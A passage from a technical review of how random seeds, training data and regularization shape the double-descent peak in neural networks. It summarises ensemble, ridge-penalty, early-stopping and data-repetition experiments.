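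Cheng and Spiegel come closest to the experiment the question requires. Their widths include 5, 6, 8, 10, 14 and 20, and the training data stay fixed across seeds. They saved every network's class probabilities on the test set, which are enough to compute the seed variance. However, they show how much the seeds differ by plotting the standard deviation of the test loss, not the variance of the predictions. They also found that averaging the probabilities over more seeds shrank the peak, so disagreement between seeds accounts for part of it.

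A more complete experiment is feasible and would separate seed variance from sampling variance on both sides of the threshold, in networks that learn their features. Repeating Neal and colleagues' design, with 10 training sets and 10 seeds at each of 13 widths, would take 1,300 runs. Cheng and Spiegel's 496 training runs took about 145 hours on H100 graphics processors, so 1,300 runs would take about 380 hours at the same average rate.

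## From different functions to different classifications: decision regions and test scores

Seed variance can peak near the threshold even if runs there don't classify more inputs differently. Two runs predict different classes for an input only if it lies on different sides of their decision boundaries, where two classes have equal scores. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* by comparing predicted classes between runs on both sides of the threshold, with the training data held fixed.

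### Agreement between seeds at different widths

Following Nakkiran and colleagues' setup, they trained ResNet18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. A parameter k sets the number of filters in the convolutional layers, and the standard network has k = 64. They trained one set of networks on clean labels and another with 20% of the labels random and wrong, using the same wrong labels in every run. With this label noise, test error had a local minimum at k = 4, peaked at k = 10 and then fell.

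To compare two trained networks, Somepalli and colleagues pick three training images at random and take the plane that passes through them. Each point in the plane is an image whose pixels are a weighted combination of the three originals. Both networks classify 2,500 points spread over the plane. The reproducibility score is

R = average over planes of (number of points with the same predicted class) / 2,500

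and they estimate it from 500 planes. If two networks agree on 2,000 points in one plane and 2,250 in another, the two planes contribute 0.8 and 0.9.

With label noise, the score was high for very narrow and very wide networks and dropped sharply near k = 10. With clean labels, the score still dipped, but too little to produce a peak in test error. Somepalli and colleagues plot these scores as curves without giving values for individual widths, so the location of the drop is clearer than its size.

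They repeated the measurement with the initialization fixed and the data varied, and found the same drop. In the main text, they compare this variation to the random sampling of training data in classical theory, but in the supplement they describe it as a change in data order. Both experiments therefore measure variation between seeds, not the effect of drawing a different training set.

The high agreement between narrow networks is also some evidence against the rival explanation, that networks disagree mainly because training ends in poor local minima. If that were the main cause, the narrowest networks should disagree at least as much as those near k = 10, but they disagree less. Narrow networks may still differ in their class probabilities, which the score does not measure.

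Agreement in a plane is also not the same as agreement on real photographs, because many points in the plane are blends of images with no clear class. For networks of standard size, trained for far fewer passes on clean labels, Somepalli and colleagues report both:

| Architecture | Test accuracy | Agreement on test images | Agreement in planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 83.7% |
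| Vision transformer | 75.5% | 86.9% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.0% | 82.6% | 66.5% |

Two ResNet18 networks disagree on about 16% of the points in a plane but only 4% of test images. A given drop in the reproducibility score near the threshold may therefore correspond to a smaller drop in agreement on test images. The table also shows that higher accuracy does not guarantee higher consistency, since the vision transformer is less accurate than the MLP-Mixer (a network without convolution or attention) but more consistent between seeds.

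### Fragments near the threshold

Somepalli and colleagues also counted the separate regions of a single predicted class in each plane and averaged the count over 1,000 planes. With label noise, this fragmentation score peaked sharply near the threshold. With clean labels, it had a peak near k = 7.

Their pictures show decision regions in planes through three correctly labeled images. A network trained on clean labels fits all three confidently by k = 4, and its boundaries change little as it grows. With label noise, the network at k = 4 has low confidence and fits only one of the three. At k = 10 it fits all three, but the plane breaks up into many irregular patches. By k = 20 there are fewer patches and the boundaries are smoother. Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) showed in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* that sensitivity to inputs also peaks near the threshold in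 random-feature models. They calculated the effect of flipping one binary input at a time.

The patches might simply be the regions around mislabeled training images, since a network that fits a wrong label must also give the wrong class to at least a small region around the image. They could also arise because the boundaries are unstable in places where no training example requires it. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that this instability accounts for most of the double descent peak.

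One reason is that the patches appear even in planes through three correctly labeled images. Another is that much wider networks fit almost all the wrong labels with far fewer patches, so fitting those labels does not require the patches.

Somepalli and colleagues also measured the distance from each of 5,000 images to the edge of its class region, in ten random directions per image. The typical distance grew as k increased from 10, including for mislabeled images, although these stayed closer to an edge than correctly labeled ones. In the pictures, mislabeled images lie just inside a region of their assigned class at k = 10 and near the center of one at k = 64. The regions around mislabeled images therefore grew while test error fell. This evidence is less direct than the count of patches, because distance in random directions does not show how many test images fall inside a region.

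Test error peaked at k = 10, where the networks had fitted most of the correctly labeled images but not all the mislabeled ones. Training error reached zero only at a much larger width. Somepalli and colleagues point out that in simple models the peak coincides with zero training error. Nakkiran and colleagues' definition of effective model complexity allows some training error, so it is consistent with a peak before every mislabeled image is fitted. Because the fit at k = 10 is incomplete, two seeds may disagree because they fit different subsets of the wrong labels, as well as because they extend the same fit in different ways.

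### Why a small boundary shift costs little accuracy

Seed variance adds directly to the expected squared test error. The connection is less direct in classification, but Geiger and colleagues give a heuristic argument for it for two-class problems.

Let f̄(x) be the average output over seeds and δf(x) the deviation of one run from that average. The boundary is where the output is zero. At a point near the boundary, a run's boundary is displaced from the average one by a distance of about

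shift ≈ |δf| / ‖∇f‖

where ‖∇f‖ measures how steeply the output changes as the input changes. Multiplying the whole output by a constant changes the deviation and the slope equally and leaves the boundary where it was. The large outputs near the threshold therefore affect classification only if the differences between runs grow faster than the slope.

Suppose the average boundary is nearly the best possible one. Inputs on it then belong to either class about equally often, so moving the boundary slightly loses about as many correct predictions as it gains. The imbalance grows in proportion to the distance from the best boundary. Adding it up over the whole shift gives

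average extra test error ∝ (shift)²

A one-dimensional example shows how this differs from the number of changed predictions. The inputs in two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1, so the best boundary is at 0.

| Position of boundary | Test error | Increase in error (percentage points) | Inputs whose predicted class changes |
|---|---|---|---|
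| 0 | 15.87% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 15.99% | 0.12 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 16.35% | 0.48 | 4.8% |
| 0.4 | 17.75% | 1.88 | 9.7% |

Doubling the shift doubles the number of changed predictions but roughly quadruples the extra error. If one seed puts the boundary at 0.1 and another puts it at −0.1, the two classifiers disagree on 4.8% of inputs and have the same test error.

The argument requires the shifts to be small and to nearly cancel when averaged over seeds, so that no first-order effect remains. The test error must also change smoothly as the boundary moves, which holds if the class distributions are smooth, for instance because the inputs contain Gaussian noise. The average boundary must be close to the best one, or seed variation might not raise the error at all. Geiger and colleagues expect this last condition to hold for their digit task, where test error is only a few percent.

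Geiger and colleagues tested the square law by averaging the outputs of m networks with different initializations, which shrinks the shift in proportion to 1/√m. The extra error fell in proportion to 1/m, as the square law predicts. Across networks of different sizes, the data were also consistent with a square law, but a fit that left the exponent free gave 2.5 instead of 2, though they describe that fit as imprecise.

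The square law assumes that a change of seed moves a shared boundary only slightly, so it is least reliable near the threshold, where the shifts are large. The fragmentation that Somepalli and colleagues found also violates this assumption, because a patch can exist for one seed and not for another.

### Many disagreements, nearly equal scores

The square law describes the average over seeds and doesn't limit how far individual runs can fall from it. In Geiger and colleagues' experiment with 20 initializations at each size, each run's test error on 50,000 test images stayed close to the average. With so many images, a run's lucky predictions near one part of the boundary largely offset its unlucky ones near another.

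Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, examined this balance on a much larger scale. Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ordinary settings, including data augmentation and weight decay, and repeated the training 60,000 times for each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, test accuracy averaged about 94.4%, with a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.149 percentage points.

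Results on individual images were much less predictable. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If these outcomes were independent, both images would be classified correctly in 21.97% of runs, close to the observed 21.84%. Jordan found that outcomes were approximately independent across the whole test set, so knowing that a run misclassified one image barely helps predict whether it misclassified another.

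Let εᵢ be the fraction of runs that misclassify test image i, and let N be the number of test images. If errors are independent,

Variance of test accuracy = Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) / N²

For the fully trained networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, close to the measured 0.149. With N = 10,000, the predicted value implies that the sum is about 210.

The same sum gives the number of images on which the outcome depends on the seed. The probability that exactly one of two runs classifies image i correctly is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), so this happens on about 420 images, or 4.2% of the test set. Each run correctly classifies roughly half of those images, so their totals typically differ by only √420, or about 20 images, which is 0.2 percentage points.

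The spread of test scores is therefore a poor measure of disagreement. If the number of images that only one of two runs classifies correctly quadrupled to 1,680, the typical difference in scores would only double, to 0.4 points. An experimenter comparing only the scores of a few seeds could easily miss such a change. This calculation assumes independent errors. Jordan tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 with one architecture, but not with networks of different widths around the threshold.

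Even the small spread in scores mostly reflects the finite test set. Jordan split the test images into two halves and checked whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. After full training, the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. To estimate how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images, Jordan subtracted the variance that independent errors would produce from the observed variance. This gave a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

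Lucky and unlucky predictions balance out only after enough training. After four passes through the training data, independent errors would give test scores a standard deviation of 0.22 points across runs, but the measured value was 0.56. Some of these runs really were better than others, and their advantage carried over to new images.

### Whether the variation is harmless

Jordan (2023) called the variance between runs "harmless and inevitable" in the subtitle of *Calibrated Chaos*, an earlier version of the paper. The argument that it is inevitable starts from calibration. In a task with two classes, A and B, the runs are calibrated if, among the test images that a fraction q of runs assign to class A, a fraction q belong to class A.

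For an image in this group, the correctness of the prediction varies between runs with variance q(1 − q). The average error rate in the group is

q × (1 − q) + (1 − q) × q = 2q(1 − q)

which is exactly twice that variance. If differences in overall quality between runs are negligible, averaging over all groups gives

Variance of test accuracy ≈ (average test error) / (2N)

With 10,000 test images and an error of 5%, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it closely predicted the measured variation.

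The result makes variation inevitable only for training procedures that are calibrated in this sense. A procedure that always produced the same classifier would not be calibrated, because its runs would agree even when they were wrong. The classifier could still be just as accurate, so good accuracy does not require disagreement between seeds.

The disagreement also does not come specifically from the initial weights. Jordan trained pairs of networks with the same seed but multiplied a single initial weight in one of them by 1.001. After 128 passes, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two entirely different seeds. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues likewise found, in *The Butterfly Effect*, that tiny perturbations early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect diminished rapidly as training went on. Because this sensitivity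 occurs in ordinary training, disagreement between two runs does not by itself show that a network is near the interpolation threshold.

"Harmless" is a fair description for someone who cares only about average accuracy on images like the training data. Such a user gains almost nothing by training many networks and keeping the one with the best test score. Benchmark comparisons can still be unreliable, because scores on a finite test set vary from network to network.

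The description does not fit a user who depends on an individual prediction. Suppose a medical service screens 10,000 patients and its networks behave like Jordan's. Two networks trained with different seeds would make nearly the same number of errors, but about 420 patients would receive a correct result from one and a wrong result from the other. The seed would determine which of them were misdiagnosed, and the accuracy figures would not show this. Retraining with a new seed could also change a patient's result even if the patient's data and the network's overall accuracy stayed the same.

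A similar problem arises for small groups of images, because lucky and unlucky predictions cancel less completely when there are fewer of them. For 100 images of typical difficulty, the independence formula gives a standard deviation in accuracy across seeds of about 1.4 percentage points, ten times that for the full test set. Even if the expected accuracy for such a group is the same for every seed, the actual number of errors varies.

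Jordan also found cases where even average accuracy depends on the seed. Across 1,000 ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 percentage points for ordinary ImageNet images, but 0.257 points for sketches of the same kinds of objects. When Jordan adapted the language model BERT-Large to recognize paraphrases, the estimate was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. Jordan had already described the result for unfamiliar images as a caveat to the title in the earlier version of the paper, and removed the word "harmless" from the title in the later version.

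## Interventions: what removes the peak and what that shows

If disagreement between seeds produces the peak, averaging the predictions of networks trained from many seeds should remove it, even though each network stays at the threshold. This prediction could fail, as it would in linear regression with fixed features, where every fully trained run at p = n ends with the same weights and averaging therefore changes nothing. Ridge penalties, early stopping and extra width can also shrink the peak, but they limit the amplification of every kind of error, so their success is weaker evidence that seed disagreement causes it.

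### Averaging over seeds and training sets

Adlam and Pennington calculate what averaging does in the random-feature model. They draw k_P random first layers and k_D independent training sets, train a model on every combination, and average all k_P × k_D predictions. The bias doesn't change, and the parts of the variance become

- V_P / k_P
- V_X / k_D and V_Xε / k_D
- V_PX / (k_P k_D) and V_PXε / (k_P k_D)

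The interaction terms, which cause the peak, shrink with either kind of averaging. For Lin and Dobriban's model at p = 1.1n, the formulas give:

| Seeds | Training sets | Models trained | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.34 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.12 |

Averaging over ten seeds lowers the peak about as much as averaging over ten training sets. If averaging over seeds flattens the peak, the seed is a cause of it, but not necessarily the only one. In Adlam and Pennington's simulations, the peak also shrank when they increased the number of either seeds or training sets.

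They also derive the best way to divide a fixed number of models between the two kinds of averaging:

k_D / k_P = (V_X + V_Xε) / V_P

The best ratio of training sets to seeds does not depend on the interaction terms, because they depend only on the total number of models. In the model above, this ratio is about 0.5 at p = 0.5n, 1.3 at p = 1.1n and 3.5 at p = 2n, so small models gain more from extra seeds and large ones from extra training sets. Near the threshold the ratio matters little, since the interaction makes up almost all of the variance.

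The formulas assume a fresh training set for each model, which practitioners rarely have. The usual substitute is bagging, which trains each model on a different bootstrap sample of one dataset, so the training sets overlap.

### Why a finite average can fail at the threshold

Dividing an infinite variance by 20 leaves it infinite. The earlier model with one training example and one random feature shows what this means in practice. With a label of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between the training and test features, the prediction is

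0.8 + 0.6 × c/a

where a and c are independent standard normal draws. The ratio c/a follows a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are so common that the average of any number of draws is as spread out as a single draw. Half of all single-seed predictions differ from 0.8 by more than 0.6, and so do half of all averages over 20 seeds, or over a million. With 12 features, by contrast, the typical deviation is 0.19 for one seed and 0.04 for an average of 20. The Cauchy distribution also appears at p = n with more training examples, provided that the features are Gaussian and there is no ridge penalty.

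In d'Ascoli and colleagues' calculations, averaging over infinitely many seeds removes the peak entirely. Their model includes a tiny ridge penalty that keeps the variance finite, so averaging can work with enough seeds.

The number of seeds needed grows quickly near the threshold. In Lin and Dobriban's model, the seed variance is about 8 at p = 1.1n and 84 at p = 1.01n. Reducing it to 0.8 takes ten seeds in the first case and about a hundred in the second.

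*Double Descent, Ensemble Emergence, and Large Model Averaging in High-Dimensional Multimodel Prediction* (2026) averages models of different sizes with equal weights, leaving out any model with exactly n parameters. The peak is lower than for a single model but remains, because the models close to the threshold have extreme variance and dominate the average.

### Ensembles of twenty trained networks

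Geiger and colleagues tried seed averaging on networks with all weights trained to tell odd digits from even ones. At each size, they averaged the outputs of 20 networks that differed only in initialization. The error of individual networks peaked at the threshold and then fell slowly, but the error of the average was nearly flat beyond the threshold. Most of the second descent on this task therefore comes from falling disagreement between initializations.

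They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks, varying the number of channels in each convolutional layer from 2 to 2,048. The threshold was just below 28 channels.

| Predictor | Channels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, just past the threshold | 40 to 64 | 67–72% |
| Average of 20 such networks | 40 to 64 | 80.5–80.7% |
| Best single network, among the widest | 1,280 | about 77.5% |

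The ensembles did about ten percentage points better than their own members and about three points better than the widest single networks. They were also smaller, because the number of weights in these networks grows roughly as the square of the number of channels. Together, 20 networks with 64 channels have about a twentieth as many weights as one network with 1,280.

Seed variance explains only part of the result. Geiger and colleagues found that ensembles of medium-sized networks, just past the threshold, did slightly better than ensembles of very wide ones, especially with convolutional networks. If extra width only made runs more consistent, the very wide ensembles would do at least as well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the kernel's change during training, which is larger in narrower networks. The medium-sized networks may learn better features, but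 their high seed variance hides this advantage until their outputs are averaged.

For a fixed amount of compute, they recommend training several networks a few times larger than the threshold size and averaging their outputs. They advise against averaging networks at the threshold, where the variance is too large for a modest ensemble to remove.

### Replacing ordinary training with a Bayesian average

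Cheng and Spiegel tested whether a different way of combining networks would remove the peak. Their five-layer convolutional networks had k channels in the first layer and up to 8k in later ones. The width k ranged from 1 to 64 for 20% label noise and from 1 to 128 for fully random labels. At each width, they compared eight ordinary runs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with an ensemble of eight runs of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

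SGLD is a noisy form of training that approximates Bayesian averaging. Each step follows the gradient of the loss, pulls the weights toward a prior distribution and adds random noise. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate and training continues indefinitely, the weights take each setting in proportion to its probability given the data. Cheng and Spiegel used a Gaussian prior and ran each chain for 200,000 steps, as many as for SGD. They discarded the first half, recorded the predicted class probabilities at ten later points, and averaged them over all eight chains.

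With 20% label noise, the SGD runs had a pronounced peak in test loss, but the SGLD ensemble did not. The difference was larger with fully random labels. At k = 14, the SGD runs had an average loss of 8.659 nats (cross-entropy with natural logarithms), which corresponds to giving the test label a typical probability of about 0.0002. The SGLD ensemble had a loss of 2.303 nats, about the best possible on random labels.

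Averaging probabilities helps most when networks are confident and disagree. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.0001. Their losses are 0.11 and 9.21, with a mean of 4.66, but the loss of their averaged probability is only 0.80. If both networks gave the same probability, averaging would not reduce the loss. For an ensemble of ordinary runs, the gap between the members' mean loss and the ensemble's loss therefore indicates disagreement.

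The SGLD comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed in this way. The prior acts like a penalty on large weights, the added noise discourages parameter settings that stop fitting the data after small changes, and each chain averages over several points in time. Any of these could lower the loss even if all the SGD runs had agreed. When Cheng and Spiegel tried longer chains and smaller steps at selected widths, the ensemble's loss changed by at most 0.019 nats, though individual predictions changed more. They caution that these checks do not establish that the chains had converged.

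### How many ordinary runs it takes

Averaging ordinary SGD runs tests the seed's role more cleanly. Cheng and Spiegel also did this with an earlier set of runs, which used a different normalization method but the same label noise. They had 64 seeds per width for 20% noise and 16 for fully random labels, and drew random subsets of seeds to see how the curve changed with ensemble size.

With 20% noise, the classification error of the averaged predictions fell steadily with width for ensembles of 32 and 64 runs, but part of the peak could remain in smaller ensembles. With fully random labels, the peak in cross-entropy shrank but was still present when all 16 runs were averaged. These results cannot show whether removing the peak takes more runs with random labels, because both the measure and the largest ensemble differ.

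The result for 20% noise is the most direct evidence that seed variance causes the peak in these networks. All runs used the same images and the same wrong labels, so averaging over seeds would not have removed a peak that came only from those labels. But the runs differed in both initialization and batch order, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

Cheng and Spiegel's experiment with random forests supports a similar conclusion. They grew a single decision tree until it fitted 10,000 digit images, then added more trees. They trained all the trees on the same images, so the trees differed only in the random choice of pixels considered at each split. Test loss peaked where one tree could fit the data and dropped sharply when they averaged in more trees. The second descent here comes from averaging over seeds, though part of the drop occurs simply because averaging softens a single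 tree's extreme probabilities.

### Ridge penalties

A ridge penalty attacks the amplification directly. In the least-squares formula, it replaces the factor 1/sₖ, which multiplies the label errors along each direction, with

sₖ / (sₖ² + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. In the first least-squares example, with two training examples and two features, the singular values are about 1.42 and 0.07. A penalty of λ = 0.1 reduces the factor for the weak direction from 14 to 0.67, but the factor for the strong direction only from 0.71 to 0.67.

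The penalty can also bring predictions from different seeds closer together. In the model with one example and one random feature, two seeds with a = 1 and a = 0.01 (and c = 1 for both) gave predictions of 1.4 and about 61. With λ = 0.1, the predictions become 1.3 and 0.06. This reduces variance but adds bias, because the second model now hardly fits its training example.

d'Ascoli and colleagues calculated the effect in the full random-feature model with penalties of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹. The weak penalty left sharp peaks in the noise and initialization variances at the threshold. The strong one removed them and also smoothed the kinks in the bias and sampling variance. They then compared the best penalty at each model size with an infinite ensemble under the weak penalty. The ensemble always had the lower test error, in a setting with as many input dimensions as training examples and little label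 noise.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, ask whether a well-chosen penalty removes the peak altogether. For linear regression with independent Gaussian features, they prove that with the best penalty, expected test error never rises as training examples are added. The best penalty is

λ = p σ² / ‖β‖²

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true weights. Stronger penalties also prevent a peak, though they give a higher error.

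One of their examples has p = 500 features, noise variance 0.25 and true squared weights that sum to 1, so the best λ is 125. Evaluating their formula for large models gives the following errors, not counting the noise in the test labels:

| Training examples n | Without a penalty | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 450 | 2.40 | 0.43 |
| 500 | infinite | 0.39 |
| 550 | 2.55 | 0.35 |
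| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The seed plays no part in this example, so removing the peak with a ridge penalty does not show that the seed caused it. The example also helps interpret the SGLD result. If the weights have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance ‖β‖²/p, the Bayesian average in linear regression is exactly the ridge solution with this λ. A Bayesian average can therefore remove a peak unrelated to initialization.

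Nakkiran and colleagues prove a matching result for model size. When models are trained on a random projection of the input, with the best penalty at each size, a larger model is never worse on average. The guarantee does not cover all data. In a counterexample with two features, one of which is rare and has very noisy labels, the expected error rises slightly, from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two, even with the best penalty for each sample size.

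"Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent" includes experiments on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. The experiments varied the strength of weight decay, the usual form of ridge penalty in neural networks. Test error peaked as width increased when there was little or no weight decay, but fell almost steadily when weight decay was set to the best strength for each width. No single strength was best for all widths, so removing the peak required tuning each network separately.

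Even when the test-error curve is smooth, predictions may be less consistent at some model sizes than at others. Lin and Dobriban prove that with the best penalty, the variance can rise and then fall while the total error has no peak, because falling bias offsets the rise in variance. They also find that a small penalty kept the same for all model sizes can leave double descent in place. Nakkiran and colleagues measured test error in their convolutional networks, not disagreement between seeds, so their experiment does not show to what extent weight decay made the runs agree.

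### Early stopping

Stopping early has nearly the same effect on linear regression as a ridge penalty. If gradient descent starts from zero and runs for a time t, the factor for each direction is

(1 − exp(−sₖ² t)) / sₖ

At t = 10 in the two-feature example, the factor is 0.69 for the weak direction and 0.71 for the strong one. By then, training has finished fitting the strong direction but has barely begun fitting the weak one. The amplification by 14 appears only after much longer training.

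Spigler and colleagues also found that the peak disappeared in their MNIST networks when they replaced the test error at the end of training with the lowest test error at any earlier time. The two errors differed strongly only near the threshold, so the researchers expect early stopping to help less as networks become very large. Their result is the best that early stopping could achieve, because they chose the stopping time using the test error itself, whereas a practitioner would have to use separate held-out data.

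These measurements are of test error, and early stopping may not make runs agree more closely. It prevents the late growth of errors along weak directions, but it can also leave networks at different stages of learning. Jordan's runs on CIFAR-10 differed more in true quality after four passes through the data than after full training, so less training does not always make runs more consistent. However, those networks were not at the threshold, and four passes may be far earlier than the best stopping time.

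### Greater width compared with more networks

Widening a network moves it away from the threshold, and several experiments have directly measured the resulting fall in variance across seeds. Whether widening takes less compute than averaging over seeds depends on the starting point.

Near the threshold, enlarging a model reduces seed variance with fewer extra parameters than ensembling does. In Lin and Dobriban's model, increasing p from 1.1n to 2n cuts seed variance from 8.1 to 0.56, while matching that by averaging models at p = 1.1n would take about 15 of them. Far beyond the threshold, ensembling needs fewer parameters than enlarging the model if all of the network's weights are trained. According to the scaling laws, the seed variance of these networks is inversely proportional to width, while the number of parameters grows as the square of the width. Cutting the variance by a factor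 of 20 therefore takes 400 times as many parameters in one network, but only 20 times as many in an ensemble.

Below the threshold, extra width can increase error. Doubling a model with p = 0.5n puts it exactly at the peak, while averaging two such models lowers their error. d'Ascoli and colleagues compared two random-feature models with one model of twice the size and found a region below the threshold where the pair did better. With plenty of training data, the larger model did better. Training the pair also took less computation, because the standard solution requires inverting a p × p matrix and the work grows roughly as p³. Doubling the model therefore takes about eight times as much computation, while training two models takes twice as much.

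Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, reach a less favorable conclusion about ensembles. They prove that when a fixed total number of random features is divided equally among K models and the ridge penalty is tuned for each K, the test error is lowest for K = 1, a single large model. The ensemble's disadvantage is small when every member has more features than there are training examples, because the error then depends mainly on the total number of features.

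This is consistent with Geiger and colleagues' results. They used no penalty on the digit task, and a tuned penalty already removes much of the variance that an ensemble would otherwise remove. Also, the number of trained parameters in a random-feature model grows only in proportion to width, so one model with K times as many features has about the same seed variance as an average of K models. In a fully trained network, K times as many parameters gives much less than K times the width. The advice to average medium-sized networks is therefore strongest for unpenalized networks that learn their features.

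### Lower test error or more agreement

The remedies differ in cost and in how directly anyone has tested their effect on seed variance near the threshold:

| Remedy | Effect on seed variance | Effect on the test-error peak in trained networks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging K seeds | Divides it by K, if it is finite | Flattens or removes it with enough seeds | K times the training and prediction |
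| SGLD ensemble | Not separated from the effects of the prior and noise | Leaves no pronounced peak | Several long runs and many stored networks |
| Ridge penalty | Reduces it in random-feature theory | Largely removes it if tuned for each size | Repeated training to tune the penalty |
| Early stopping | Not measured in the tests of the peak | Removes it at the best stopping time | Held-out data, but less training |
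| Greater width | Measured to fall beyond the threshold | Produces the second descent | A larger model to train and run |

Two ensembles that average the predictions of networks trained from separate groups of seeds agree more closely than two single networks do. The individual networks still disagree as much as before, so someone who retrains regularly would have to retrain the whole ensemble each time to keep this benefit.

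Other studies measure agreement between runs directly, but in ordinary networks rather than across the threshold. They use churn, the fraction of test inputs for which two runs predict different classes. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found substantial churn between repeated runs of standard image networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even among correctly classified images. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) reduced churn between seeds by averaging each network's weights during training. Averaging reduced churn more than an earlier method that trains two networks to agree, which doubles the training compute. Because averaging needs only one training run per predictor, it would be a remedy that takes little compute to test near the threshold.

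Methods that reduce seed variance may do little when the training data also change. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained classifiers on bootstrap samples of nine chemistry datasets. Two classifiers trained on different samples differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases. Bagging five networks cut the disagreement by 40% to 54%. Averaging five networks trained from different seeds on the same bootstrap sample did not reduce it consistently, and neither did averaging weights over a training run.

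The variance formulas predict this result for networks far from the threshold. In Lin and Dobriban's model, averaging five seeds removes 78% of the total variance at p = 1.1n but none at p = 4n, where all the variance comes from the training data. For most of the chemistry datasets, the networks had about 590,000 parameters and at most 4,658 training examples, so by a rough count they were far past the threshold, though Prastalo and Jablonka did not vary the width to locate it. Repeating the comparison of bagging with seed averaging at several widths would test whether the benefit of extra seeds is concentrated near the peak.

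## Seed variation in current practice: when the threshold explains it and when it does not

Most of the experiments above trained networks on the same images many times. Large language models learn to predict the next token of a text (a word or part of a word), and they are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, which keeps them away from interpolation. They still vary between seeds, so in practice much of the variation needs another explanation.

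### One pass through the data

Language models are usually trained on enough data per parameter to put them far below the threshold. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard advice for a limited compute budget is about 20 training tokens per parameter, and that developers who want a model that is cheap to run may use 2,000. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that few deployed models follow the standard ratio, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. Each token is a prediction for the model to fit, so predictions outnumber parameters by at least 20 to 1.

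A single pass also gives the model only one update from each passage, so the loss on each new batch measures how well the model predicts unseen text. That loss stays well above zero because text is partly unpredictable. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a curve to six small models and estimated that their loss would level off at 2.365 nats per token even with unlimited compute, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% for the correct token. The effective model complexity of one-pass training, meaning the number of examples it can fit almost exactly, is therefore far smaller than the number of examples the model sees.

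### Repeating part of the data

A model can reach near-zero loss on one part of its data while its loss on the rest stays well above zero. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained language models on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% were copies of a small subset. They varied the size of the subset and the number of copies together to keep the total amount of repeated text constant.

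Test loss was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data was repeated about 100 times, which raised its test loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters. The damage peaked where the training loss on the repeated subset approached zero, and Hernandez and colleagues recommend treating this near-zero loss as a practical warning sign. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. With 50%, the rise became a long plateau.

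They explain the damage by noting that memorizing repeated data can lower the average training loss even if the model predicts the rest less well. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of roughly 2.0 nats per token, and one half its size has about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data but predicts the rest only as well as the smaller model. Its average loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly better than 2.0, so training favors memorization. The damage is greatest for repeated subsets of intermediate size, because a tiny subset takes little capacity to memorize and a large one repeated only a few times is too hard to memorize.

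Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer architectures of 34 to 344 million parameters. Loss peaked at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and 155 for the largest, and the repeated subset at the peak grew from about 50,000 tokens to 4.5 million. The peak loss was only 1.0% to 4.2% higher than the loss from training without repeats. But loss falls slowly with compute, so the increase for the largest model was equivalent to losing a third of its training compute.

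They also found the peak in linear regression with duplicated examples and some features missing from the model. The missing features leave a residual on each example, as in the least-squares analysis. Residuals of independent examples partly cancel, but all copies of one example share the same residual. The variance from the residuals therefore grows as r² for r copies, compared with r for r independent examples. The regression has no random initialization, so a peak like this can arise without seed variance. The language-model experiments measured test loss, so they do not show whether runs with different seeds also disagree most at the peak.

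### Repeating the whole corpus

The cost of repeating an entire corpus depends on both the number of passes and the size of the model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated training with training on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss was nearly proportional to

z = (R − 1) × p / n

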